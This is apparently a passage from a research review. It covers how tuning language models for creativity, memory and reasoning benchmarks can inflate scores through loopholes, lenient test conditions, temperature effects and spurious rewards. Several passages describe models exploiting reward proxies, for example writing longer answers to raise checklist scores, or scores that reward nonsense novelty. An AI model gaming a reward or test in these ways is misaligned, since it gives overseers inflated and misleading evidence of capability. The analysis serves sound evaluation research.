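These terms have loopholes. A random string of letters is extremely surprising, and because the novelty formula ignores the sign of the difference, an answer whose words are unusually similar also counts as novel. The method limits this problem by applying the weights only to answers that people wrote and other people preferred, so the model gains nothing by inventing random strings.

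The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in this way. Each Llama variant scored highest on the measure it was trained to raise. Adding the quality term raised quality but lowered the score on that measure. The Llama variant trained only for surprise completed "At a sleepover we ..." with "Operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland."

In *Training Emergent Joint Associations*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025, not the group that studied Chatbot Arena) used reinforcement learning with a language model as the grader. The grader used a checklist to score how unusual each answer's associations were, how many there were, how many categories they spanned and how detailed the answer was. The combined score was the reward. They trained three models, Deepseek-distill-7B, Phi-4-13B and Phi-3.5-instruct, for 100 rounds. A model could raise its scores for detail and number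 of associations just by writing longer answers.

Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, avoided ratings in training by using the word game Codenames. One player sees which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue, and another player uses the clue to guess the targets. A good clue for "chair", "altar" and "stage" might be "platform". The model learned both roles, with a frozen copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash guessing from its clues. The reward is

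share of targets guessed − share of non-targets guessed − share of guesses not on the board

For example, on a board with four targets and five non-targets, guessing three targets and one non-target gives a reward of 3/4 − 1/5 = 0.55. A clue has to be remote enough to connect several words and clear enough for the guesser to follow, so this reward also measures a form of usefulness. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights on 3,680 game positions.

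### What carried over to other tasks

After the Codenames training, Deshpande and colleagues ran ten creativity benchmarks, most of which look nothing like the game. These are some of the results:

| Measure | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses, rated creativity | 2.50 → 2.50 | 2.86 → 2.93 | 3.37 → 3.35 |
| Unrelated words, average distance | 0.552 → 0.542 | 0.538 → 0.528 | 0.584 → 0.589 |
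| Short stories, rated creativity | 2.28 → 2.15 | 2.67 → 2.67 | 2.67 → 2.86 |
| One word that links three others | 5.5% → 5.9% | 11.4% → 12.6% | 34.3% → 35.1% |

(The distances come from a different formula, so they aren't comparable with DAT scores such as 78.)

The largest model, at 8B, improved on 20 of 23 measures. If the training had no effect and the measures were independent, this would happen about once in 4,000 tries. But several measures come from the same benchmark, and a single lucky training run could raise many of them together. Counted by benchmark, the model improved on 8 of 10, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. Some transfer probably does occur at this size, but most of the gains are small, and the rating on the Alternative Uses Task, the best-known test in the set, hardly changed at any model size.

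It is also unclear whether learning to connect words caused the gains. The trained models' reasoning was 1.36 times as long at 8B and 2.45 times as long at 1.7B, and Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning or the reasoning format could explain part of the effect. Longer reasoning can also hurt. One of the few tests that resemble Codenames is Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four themed groups. After training, the share of these puzzles that the 8B model solved perfectly fell from 50.8% to 47.2%. The trained model put a word in two groups more often than the original model did, and the two models did equally well with reasoning switched off.

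The gains after the associative training look larger. Singh and colleagues report improvements of 9.8 to 13.4% on stories and 8.7 to 10.2% on charts, but language models judged both. Programming is a more convincing check, because code either passes its tests or fails. On programming, two models improved by 8.3% and 7.2%, and the third got 1.5% worse. Another table in the same paper gives 7.9%, 6.3% and −1.2% for what appears to be the same comparison. The researchers compared each trained model only with its original version, not with one given the same amount of training under a different reward, so we can't tell whether rewarding associations made the difference.

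### What human raters add

Singh and colleagues also checked their reward against people's ratings of a sample of stories and found a correlation of 0.78, which is high for a creativity measure. The ratings still leave about 39% of the variation in the reward unexplained (0.78² is about 0.61), and training can exploit that part. The correlation may also weaken as the model starts to write different stories, as it may for any proxy that a model is trained to maximize. The mean human rating was between 3.5 and 3.8 for each model, but the paper gives no separate ratings from before and after training. The correlation is therefore evidence that the reward was a reasonable measure at the start of training, but not that people found the trained models more creative.

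Ismayilzada and colleagues had fifteen people compare the models' endings for unfinished sentences, a task that was not in the training data. The raters made 320 comparisons and didn't know that models had written the endings. They preferred the Llama variant trained for novelty, diversity and surprise to all four alternatives, which included the original Llama and GPT-4o. The variant also trained for quality did slightly less well.

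This is the best evidence that tuning for creativity measures can produce something people recognise as more creative, but it is narrow, since all the endings were for four sentences. For each sentence, the researchers showed raters each model's four answers with the highest automatic scores, so the result describes selected answers rather than typical ones. They asked raters to look for original, unique and innovative ideas and did not mention usefulness. Usefulness matters little in a one-sentence ending, but an invention or a long story has to work as well as surprise people.

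Deshpande and colleagues had no human ratings of their trained models. Claude Opus 4.7 rated the stories and alternative uses, so any taste it shares with Heilig's judges would affect the results.

### Fewer different answers

A rating of one answer at a time gives a model no reason to vary its answers. If P(y) is the probability of answer y and M(y) its score, the average score is

Σ P(y) · M(y)

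Suppose a model has two good story ideas, with scores of 0.80 and 0.79. Using each half the time averages 0.795, while always using the first gives 0.80. Reinforcement learning therefore favours dropping the second idea, even though readers might like it just as much. Many training methods counter this with a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Deshpande and colleagues used none.

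Deshpande and colleagues asked each model for 100 lists of ten unrelated words and counted the distinct words among the 1,000. The count fell from 201 to 101 at 1.7B and from 158 to 106 at 4B. The average distance between words in a list fell by only about 2% in both models, so someone who looked only at that score would have missed most of the change. At 8B, the count rose from 259 to 283. They suggest that larger models have already mastered the easy problems and gain more from variety on the hard ones, but three models are too few to establish that.

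Variety also matters across models. Ismayilzada and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025) on how similar different language models' creative answers are. If a hundred people ask for a story idea and get nearly the same one, each might reasonably rate it as original, and switching to another company's model may not help much.

Rewarding variety can make a model's answers more varied. Ismayilzada and colleagues tested their models on NoveltyBench, a benchmark that asks for ten answers to each prompt and counts how many differ enough from one another that a user would benefit from seeing them all. Their models had the highest novelty scores on its leaderboard at the time. This is stronger evidence than a rise in semantic distance, because the benchmark uses a separate measure based on human judgements of whether two answers differ. The version trained with ordinary fine-tuning and no creativity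 terms scored lower on novelty but higher on quality. The quality score comes from the same reward model that supplied the quality term in training, so we can't tell from it whether people would find the more varied answers worse.

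## Tuning for memory tests

Practice on one memory test can raise the score enormously without improving memory in general, and the clearest example is a human case. Memory still looks easier to test than creativity, because an examiner can check a recalled answer against the original.

### The student who could repeat 82 digits

In the digit-span test, an examiner reads out random digits, one per second, and the person repeats them in order. After a correct answer the next list is one digit longer, and after a mistake it is one digit shorter. Most people can repeat about seven digits. Psychologists have long treated a person's digit span as a measure of short-term memory, which holds whatever the person is attending to at the moment.

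In May 1978 a student known as S.F. began practising the digit-span test several times a week. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) reports that his span rose from 7 digits to 70 after 18 months. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) gives his best result after two years as 82. The best-known account is a 1980 paper by Ericsson, Chase and Faloon.

For the first four days S.F. mostly repeated the digits to himself, reached eight or nine, and said he could go no further. On the fifth day he passed ten. He was a very good long-distance runner, and he had started to hear groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later learned to turn groups that could not be times into ages or dates, so 893 became 89.3, the age of a very old man.

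These codes can't explain the whole improvement. If he could hold seven items, each a group of up to four digits, his limit would have been 28 digits. Before each list, he also planned how to divide it into groups of four digits, then groups of three, and how to gather the groups into larger bundles. Each group then had a fixed place in an outline he already knew, and he recalled the groups by going through the outline in order. Another volunteer invented an elaborate code based on dates and times of day but never built such an outline, and she got stuck at about 18 digits.

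Chase and Ericsson tested this explanation by changing the digits. When S.F. averaged 16 digits, lists that he couldn't turn into running times lowered his average by about 20%, and lists made entirely of possible running times raised it by more than 25%. After he had practiced for three months, they switched him to letters, and his span dropped to about six consonants, which is ordinary. Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *Can short-term memory be trained?*, put his letter span at seven throughout the training, which is also ordinary.

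S.F. had learned to store digits in long-term memory very quickly, but his short-term memory was no larger than before. Anyone who tested him only on digits would have credited him with more than ten times the normal memory. The skill itself was real, since at the end of an hour's session he could recall about 80% of all the digits he had heard, while beginners recall almost none. He could also teach it. A second runner who learned the system reached 68 digits, though his letter span didn't rise either.

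### Three kinds of memory in a language model

A language model has no single memory to enlarge. Researchers use the word for at least three abilities and test each one differently:

| Ability | Usual test |
|---|---|
| Holding facts in the weights | Ask about a fact with no text to consult |
| Recalling details from a long input | Hide a sentence in a long text and ask about it |
| Keeping old abilities while learning new ones | Repeat the old tests after each change |

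A gain in one of these can come with a loss in another. Training a model hard on a new passage may store the passage in its weights but make it forget something it learned earlier. The 27-billion-weight model raised its own mathematics score by 6.6 points with an edit that makes old text fade faster from its running summary. The same edit might make it harder for the model to recall the opening of a long document, which a mathematics score would not show.

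### Writing a fact into the weights

Fine-tuning can teach a model a fact, but it spreads the change over many weights. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which looks for the place in the network where a fact has the most influence and rewrites a matrix there. Their follow-up, MEMIT, writes many facts at once across several layers.

Both methods treat a layer as a lookup table. A vector k, the key, represents the subject of a fact, such as a person. The matrix W turns it into another vector, Wk, which carries what the model associates with that subject. To install a new association v, the simplest edit is

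W ← W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. ROME uses a refined version that accounts for the keys the layer usually receives, so that the edit disturbs other facts less.

Researchers usually score such an edit in three ways. Efficacy, or reliability, is whether the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. Generalisation is whether it gives that answer when the question is reworded. Locality is whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. In one example, researchers teach a model that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. They test generalisation by asking who her spouse was, and locality by asking when London's clock tower was built.

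These scores cover nearly everything one would want from a single edit, and by 2025 the leading methods had near-perfect efficacy. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, suspected that the high scores came from the way researchers collected the models' answers. They took questions that models had got wrong from three public question-answering collections, edited in the right answers one at a time, and scored each edited model under both customary and realistic conditions. Across 17 combinations of method and model, average efficacy was 95.6% on the customary test and 38.9% on the realistic one. Efficacy also fell on two established editing benchmarks, from about 96% to 43.8% and 55.7%, so the choice of questions was not the main reason for the drop.

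#### Where the points went

The customary test helps the model in four ways:

- It asks the question in exactly the form used for the edit, with no surrounding instructions.
- After each token the model produces, it supplies the correct token as the basis for the next one. Researchers call this teacher forcing.
- It cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one.
- It gives partial credit for each matching token.

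Suppose the model answers "Juan" where it should have said "Horacio". Under teacher forcing, it still receives "Horacio" before it produces the next word, so it may then get "Coppola" right and earn half marks. Someone asking the model a real question can't give it this help, because they would already need to know the answer.

Yang and colleagues removed the four kinds of help using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 of the questions. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it:

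| Conditions | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A language model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

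FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while WISE and GRACE store new facts in extra modules and leave the original weights unchanged. For every method except GRACE, the last step, letting the model stop by itself, lowers the score most. The edited model then often gives the right answer but keeps repeating it or adds something false. One model correctly answered April 1st, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

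Part of the fall from 96% to 39% is therefore due to how answers end. A model that repeats the right name six times has stored the fact in some sense, and a researcher studying storage could reasonably count that as a success. But editing methods are meant to produce usable answers, and by that standard the repeated name is a failure.

The customary test also hid large differences between methods. On Llama-2-7B, all six methods scored between 92.9% and 100% on it, while their realistic scores ranged from 1.2% to 61.1%. A loop that selected methods by the customary score would have ranked GRACE (98.3%) above ROME (95.5%), although GRACE scored 1.2% on the realistic test and ROME scored 58.5%.

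SEAL's memory test avoids most of these problems. Zweiger and colleagues had the adapted model write its own answers to questions that differ in form from the notes it trained on. GPT-4.1 then graded the answers and was instructed to allow extra detail but no contradiction of the reference answer. This test design may be one reason why SEAL's score of 47.0% is well below the near-perfect scores in the editing literature.

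### A thousand edits in a row

A propose-test-keep loop applies each edit on top of the ones before it. To see how editing methods cope with that, Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another and then asked about all of them. FT-M did best, with an average of 40.5% over three models. The other methods averaged under 3%. (The paper gives 9.3% for them, but its own table yields that figure only when FT-M is included.)

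Although FT-M led, it retained only 22.9% of the new facts on Llama-3-8B and scored 0.4% on the locality test, which means its edits had changed nearly every unrelated answer. GRACE scored 100% on locality with all three models but only about 2% on the new facts. An editor that does nothing would also score 100% on locality, so that score means little by itself.

A small calculation shows how one fact damages another. Let W be a single row of two weights, (0, 0), and let the first fact have the key (1, 0) and the value 10. The formula above gives W = (10, 0). The second fact has the key (0.6, 0.8) and should have the value 2, but the current weights give 6. Correcting this error of −4 changes the row to

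(10, 0) − 4 · (0.6, 0.8) = (7.6, −3.2)

The second fact is now right, since 0.6 · 7.6 − 0.8 · 3.2 = 2. The first fact's value has dropped from 10 to 7.6 because the two keys overlap. Storing a thousand facts in one layer produces many such overlaps.

Writing all the facts together should help, because the method can then search for one change that suits them all. MEMIT did work best with all 1,000 facts in a single batch, and much worse with smaller batches. When Yang and colleagues used it to write 100 facts in five batches of 20, recall of the first batch fell sharply as later batches were added, and each new batch was learned less well than the one before. FT-M showed the opposite pattern, working best with one fact at a time. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, even the best combination of method and batch size scored below 30%.

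Another approach allows only changes that preserve the outputs for earlier keys. AlphaEdit, published in 2025, is the best-known method of this type. In the example, changing the second weight does not affect the output for the key (1, 0). Setting the row to (10, −5) gives 0.6 · 10 − 0.8 · 5 = 2 for the second fact and leaves the first at 10. This change has a length of 5, compared with 4 for the unprotected edit. Protecting two independent keys uses up both dimensions of this row and leaves no room for a third fact. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so it fills up much later, but protecting more keys still leaves less freedom to add facts.

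### Losing old passages and old skills

Researchers call this difficulty catastrophic forgetting. It has affected neural networks for as long as people have trained them on one task after another, and psychologists described it in simple networks in 1989. As in the two-weight example, it happens because training on new material lowers the error on that material but does nothing to preserve what the same weights did before.

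Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL for forgetting. They gave the model eight passages in sequence, updated its weights after each one, and after every update asked again about all the passages so far. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as self-edits accumulated, although it never collapsed completely. The standard errors are between about 2 and 4 percentage points, so a small drop after a single update could be chance, and the steady decline across updates is better evidence of forgetting.

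SEAL's reward did nothing to discourage the decline. It depends only on questions about the current passage, so notes that teach this passage well earn the full reward even if they erase the previous one. The researchers had not trained the model to retain anything and wanted only a baseline. They suggest, but did not try, two kinds of remedy: a reward that penalises losses on earlier passages, and edits restricted the way AlphaEdit restricts them.

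In a later project, *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) used retention to help decide which edits to keep. They had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that compute new weights for small networks without gradient descent. For each candidate edit, they subtracted the number of inputs it broke from the number it fixed, separately for new and old inputs. They discarded any candidate with a net loss of more than 20 on 4,000 old images (0.5%), then chose the remaining one with the highest total.

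These small networks improved substantially. One had learned to follow commands in a toy language but had been trained on the word "jump" only by itself. A program changed 257 of its weights and raised its accuracy on longer commands containing "jump" from 0% to 99.8%, without changing its accuracy on the old commands. A simulated agent that could only walk to objects learned to pick them up from eight demonstrations and succeeded 98.4% of the time. Ordinary training on the same demonstrations reached at most 1.1% when it had to preserve the agent's ability to walk to objects. Li and colleagues also wrote six programs for image networks that had already been edited to handle noise. The programs raised accuracy on low-contrast images by 5.23 to 14.50 points and preserved the gain from the earlier edit.

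Two successive edits may not show what happens after a thousand, and none of these networks stores facts as a language model does. The rule also counts only the net change in correct answers, so an edit that ruins 100 old answers and repairs 80 others loses only 20 and passes. That may be fine for image accuracy, but not for memory, because remembering 80 other names does little to make up for forgetting 100. And if a loop allowed each edit to lose 0.5 points relative to the previous version, 20 edits could lose 10 points without breaking the rule.

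### Finding a sentence and using it

A model can recall information from a long input without any change to its weights, but editing the weights can affect this recall, and the usual test for it is very easy to tune for. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, the examiner puts one unrelated sentence, the needle, somewhere in a long text and asks the model about it. Repeating this with different needle positions and text lengths shows where in the text the model's recall fails.

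The needle usually stands out from its surroundings, and the question often repeats its words. If the text contains "Mara's locker code is 4417" and the question is "What is Mara's locker code?", the model can find the matching words and copy what comes next without understanding the rest of the text, or even the sentence. A loop rewarded for this could keep an edit that strengthens word matching or draws attention to out-of-place sentences. Like S.F.'s use of running times, this would be a real skill that works for one kind of material.

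Other tests require more than matching words. A test might state that Mara lives next to the Colosseum and ask who lives in Rome. The NoLiMa benchmark (2025) uses similar pairs. RULER, which Nvidia researchers released in 2024, includes tasks such as following a chain of references through a text and finding its most frequent words. Models of that time that scored almost perfectly on the simple needle test did much worse on RULER's harder tasks as the text got longer.

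Some of that gap follows from arithmetic. If a model with a needle score of 95% finds any one fact 95% of the time, and its misses are independent, it finds all the facts needed for a five-fact question 77% of the time and for a ten-fact question only 60% of the time. A reader of a long report might ask questions like these. The model can also make mistakes in using the facts it finds. But harder tests mix memory with reasoning, so an edit that improves reasoning can raise the score while recall stays the same. Running the same questions on a short text that contains only the relevant facts helps separate recall from reasoning.

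### Disputes over long-term memory

Long-term memory benchmarks consist of questions about conversations spread over weeks or months. LoCoMo (2024) uses long simulated conversations between two people, and some of its questions have no answer in the conversation. LongMemEval (2024) also includes unanswerable questions, as well as questions about facts that change over the course of the conversations. Many systems tested on these benchmarks save notes in a separate database and leave the model's weights unchanged, so a high score may not measure what the model itself retains.

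In 2025 Mem0 and Zep, two companies that sell memory systems, publicly disputed each other's results on the LoCoMo benchmark. Zep said Mem0 had set up Zep's product incorrectly, and Mem0 objected to how Zep had counted unanswerable questions. Zep also criticised the benchmark because its conversations are short enough for a current model to read in full, without needing a long-term memory.

A memory test's score depends on how its unanswerable questions are counted. Suppose a test has 1,500 answerable questions and 450 unanswerable ones, and a system gets 900 and 300 of them right. It scores 60% on the answerable questions and 62% on the full test. If someone adds the 300 to the correct answers but leaves the 450 out of the total, the score rises to 80%. A system that replies "I don't know" to every question scores 23% on the full test without remembering anything.

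The choice of judge can affect scores too. One judge may accept "in the spring" when the reference answer is "in April", while another may require the month. Neither is wrong, but their scores aren't comparable, and tuning against the lenient judge can favor edits that make answers vaguer.

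## Tuning for intelligence and reasoning tests

An intelligence test for people contains tasks that look unrelated, such as defining words, repeating digits backwards and finding the missing piece of a pattern. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He attributed this to a general factor, g, that contributes to all of them. Psychologists have since found the same tendency in almost every large collection of mental tests. An IQ score is mainly an attempt to estimate g.

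In the simplest version of the theory, a person's score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢ g + sᵢ

with everything measured in standard deviations. The loading λᵢ is how strongly g influences the test, and sᵢ is whatever affects that test alone, including luck. Puzzles in which a person completes a grid of figures have a high loading, say 0.8, and tests of copying symbols quickly have a lower one, say 0.4.

The formula predicts that if a course raises g by half a standard deviation, scores will rise by 0.40 on the puzzles and 0.20 on the symbols. A course that raises only one sᵢ will raise only the score on that test. Finding out whether people have become more intelligent therefore requires giving them many tests. If they have, the gains should be largest on the tests with the highest loadings.

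### Attempts to raise intelligence in people

The best-known attempt used dual n-back. Squares appear at different places on a screen while a voice reads out letters, and the player responds whenever the position or the letter matches the one n steps earlier. The program raises n as the player improves. Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, had young adults practise this for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days. The trained group gained 0.65 standard deviations on pattern puzzles, compared with 0.25 for an untrained group. People who trained longer gained more. The result attracted a lot of attention because the puzzles look nothing like dual n-back.

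The study had two weaknesses. The untrained group did nothing between the tests, so the trained group may simply have tried harder the second time. And the psychologist David Moody pointed out in 2009 that most participants had ten minutes for a test that normally allows 45, so few of them can have reached the hard puzzles at the end.

Redick and colleagues (2013), in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, corrected for both. One group did 20 sessions of dual n-back, a second did 20 sessions of an unrelated visual search task that also got harder as participants improved, and a third did no training. All three groups took 17 tests of mental ability. The n-back group became much better at n-back but did no better than the other groups on the ability tests.

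Pooled results depend heavily on the comparison group. Au and colleagues (2015) combined 20 studies of n-back training and found an average gain of 0.24 standard deviations, or 3 to 4 IQ points. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 87 publications on working-memory training of all kinds. They found reliable gains on tasks similar to the training, but no convincing gain in intelligence when the comparison group had also practised something.

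Taking an IQ test is also practice for it, and people who repeat one usually score higher. *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) combined 64 studies of almost 27,000 people. After statistical corrections, the correlation between a test's g loading and its gain was −1.00, so the tests that best reflect general intelligence, or g, improved least. The corrections partly explain why the correlation is perfect, and critics have shown that comparing loadings with gains in this way can mislead. But more direct evidence points in the same direction. Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg (2015) tracked the eye movements of 35 people who took the same kind of pattern test twice, and could attribute about a third of the variation in their gains to changes in how they scanned the puzzles. A test's g loading describes people taking it for the first time, whereas a repeat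 score partly reflects what they learned about the test.

Intelligence may still be changeable. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) estimate that each extra year of schooling adds one to five IQ points, although psychologists dispute whether schooling raises general intelligence (g) or separate skills.

### What stands in for intelligence in a model

For language models, researchers mostly use mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers, and abstract puzzles such as those in ARC. Some also give models IQ tests written for people, which is harder to justify. An IQ of 100 is the average for people of the same age who took the test under the same conditions, and a model may have read the questions and answers in training. The loadings are also calculated from people's scores. Repeating eight digits backwards is some evidence of how well a person reasons, but not of how well a program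 does, because one line of code can do it perfectly.

Something like g appears when researchers compare models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found that models good at one tended to be good at the others. However, those models differ in size and training data, and editing a single model may not change the same things that separate a large model from a small one.

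### Answers that never end

The largest gains from weight editing are in mathematics, and they come from Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that gets stuck in loops. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated GPT-6 Astra's experiment on this model with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor. Claude could test its edits on 10, 25 or 50 batches of 64 practice problems. The original model scored 6.7% on MATH-500. Every answer it finished was correct, but 93.3% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

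A score on such a test is roughly a product:

score = share of answers finished × accuracy among finished answers

| Version | Finished | Accuracy among finished | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| Edited, 10 batches | 60.9% | 83.9% | 51.4% |
| Edited, 25 batches | 71.2% | 77.0% | 55.2% |
| Edited, 50 batches | 67.3% | 85.3% | 58.1% |

(The products fall up to 0.7 points short of the scores, probably because a few answers gave their result before they hit the limit.)

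The whole gain comes from the first factor. The second fell, but that doesn't mean the edits made the model worse at mathematics. The original finished only a few answers, probably to the easiest problems, and the edited versions also finished harder ones. For the same reason, the original's perfect accuracy on those answers doesn't show that it could have solved the other problems if it had stopped in time.

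All three edits acted on the model's output. Claude reduced the strength of the final normalisation, made the model less likely to produce the word "Wait", which it kept using to restart its reasoning, and made it more likely to produce the marker that ends the reasoning. With 50 batches, these edits changed 6,144 weights. Astra had edited two middle layers instead.

#### How much of the gain is temperature

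Before a language model picks a token, it gives every candidate a number z, and the chance of picking that candidate is proportional to

exp(z / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. A high temperature makes the choice more random. The final normalisation multiplies every z by the same factor, so shrinking it by a factor s has the same effect as raising the temperature from T to T/s. With T = 0.6 and s = 0.6, the model behaves as if the temperature were 1.0.

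A small example shows why raising the temperature breaks loops. Suppose "Wait" has a z 2 higher than its only rival's. At a temperature of 0.6, the model picks "Wait" 97% of the time, and picks it ten times in a row 70% of the time. At 1.0, these chances drop to 88% and 28%. Fan and colleagues had banned this kind of scaling in their self-editing sessions.

To see how much the scaling did alone, Kundu tested versions with only that part of each edit. For the 50-batch edit the scores were:

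| Test | Original | Scaling only | Full edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6.7% | 20.9% | 58.1% |
| GSM8K | 11.6% | 39.4% | 68.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 22.2% | 52.2% | 54.2% |

With the slightly stronger scaling in the other two edits, MATH-500 reached 22.1%. Temperature therefore accounts for about a third of the gain on MATH-500, half of it on GSM8K and nearly all of it on IFEval. The term "temperature" is slightly imprecise here, because the scaling also strengthens a penalty on words that have already appeared, from 1.5 to between 2.2 and 2.5. But in one run with the temperature set to 1.0, the unedited model scored 19.6% on MATH-500, so most of the gain attributed to temperature on that test was possible without editing the weights.

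The changes to "Wait" and the end marker added another 29 to 37 points on MATH-500. Kundu tested them only on top of the scaling, so their effect alone is unknown. Kundu also ran only one session for each number of batches. The grading rules predate the sessions, according to the paper, but Kundu didn't deposit them with anyone else.

After the edits, only 1 to 7% of MATH-500 answers ended in a loop, compared with 90% before, but 29 to 39% still reached the token limit. Those answers contained long reasoning that didn't repeat itself but never reached a conclusion. Someone who counted only loops would think the fault was almost fixed, even though users would still not get about a third of the answers.

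### Whether removing an obstacle raises the trait

Both editors also worked on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Claude's final edit moved its MATH-500 score from 9.2% to 8.3%, a change small enough to be chance, and Astra had done no better. Hu and colleagues' experiments with the larger Qwen3.5-9B fit this pattern imperfectly. One edit raised its score on practice mathematics by 29.69 points but lowered its MATH-500 score by 0.35 points. This is weak evidence that the gain failed to transfer, because the unedited model already scored 97.70% on MATH-500 and could have gained at most 2.3 points. On scientific problems, where the 9B model had more room to improve, an edit raised its score by 3.03 points.

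The edits arguably made the small model more capable. It is far more likely to answer a mathematics problem correctly, and its scores also rose on other benchmarks when Hu and colleagues tested their mathematics edit on them. The gain was 12.18 points on IFEval, and on SciBench, a set of university science problems, the score rose from 1.38% to 21.48%. The edit that Astra had designed for SciBench reached 18.49%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the model with the mathematics edit scored 28.28%, but guessing would give about 25%.

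A higher g would raise many different test scores together, but so would giving glasses to a short-sighted person who had taken every test without them. Their scores would rise on nearly every printed test because poor eyesight had kept the earlier scores too low, not because the glasses had made them cleverer.

Whether the edits improved the model's reasoning or only made it usable depends on how well the unedited model could have done under better conditions, and there are signs that it could have done much better. Kundu found that with the model's separate reasoning phase switched off, none of its 256 answers to four easy prompts reached the limit. Nobody has reported the unedited model's MATH-500 score with that phase off, but if it were 40%, the best edit would have added about 18 points to what the model could already do, instead of 51. The evidence so far supports the claim that the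 edits made the model usable in a mode where it had hardly worked, but not the claim that they improved its reasoning, and the failure on Gemma counts against the second claim.

### Gains from random rewards

Ordinary training can also raise a mathematics score by bringing out what a model could already do. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, so a wrong answer was as likely to be rewarded as a right one. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so only 7.7 points of that gain depended on rewarding the right answers.

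The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. When the rewards are random, every answer's advantage averages zero, so training should on average produce no net change.

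Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a limit called clipping, which stops a single update from raising a token's probability by more than, say, 20%. A token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. For a token at 0.90, the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Random updates therefore tend to reinforce what the model already does most often. This model often works through problems by writing Python-like code that it never runs, and answers that include such code are more likely to be correct. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families often gained nothing from the same training.

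One explanation for the gains from random rewards is that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, cites an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.60% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B for 3.80%. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue instead that a strong model gives few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, which can produce gains even if the model has not seen the test. According to the review, they consider the clipping effect too small to explain the gains.

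Part of the gain may not need any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers as the original result, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. A replication, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), found that the official chat format substantially lowers this model's score. That understates its starting ability and makes a gain look bigger, as with the looping model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with officially reported ones, and argue that training should at least beat the improvement from a better prompt alone.

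#### Training without any problems

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, and still found gains from random rewards. In one experiment they replaced each question with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve it and show the reasoning, so the model never saw a mathematics problem during training. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training can't have taught the model arithmetic, so it must have made the model more likely to use arithmetic it had already learned.

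These figures describe the best runs, and results from training with random rewards vary widely between runs. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When trained on answers written by the earlier version, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run. The average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, and that run accounts for 4.2 of them. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average.

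A tuning loop that ran the training 16 times and kept the top scorer would select the model that scored 80%. The improvement on these problems would be real, since luck with the questions could not produce a gain of 66 points. The loop's operator might still wrongly credit the reward, which contained no information, when the useful information came from the test used to select the model.

Mao and colleagues also show that models with the same score may differ in ways the score doesn't measure. Two OLMo versions both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other 55%. A gain after tuning therefore depends on the model's history as well as the tuning. In its summary for the 2026 ICML conference, *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing any new method on several model families and including a random-reward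 run as a control. The creativity and memory experiments described earlier had no such control.

### Puzzles designed to resist preparation

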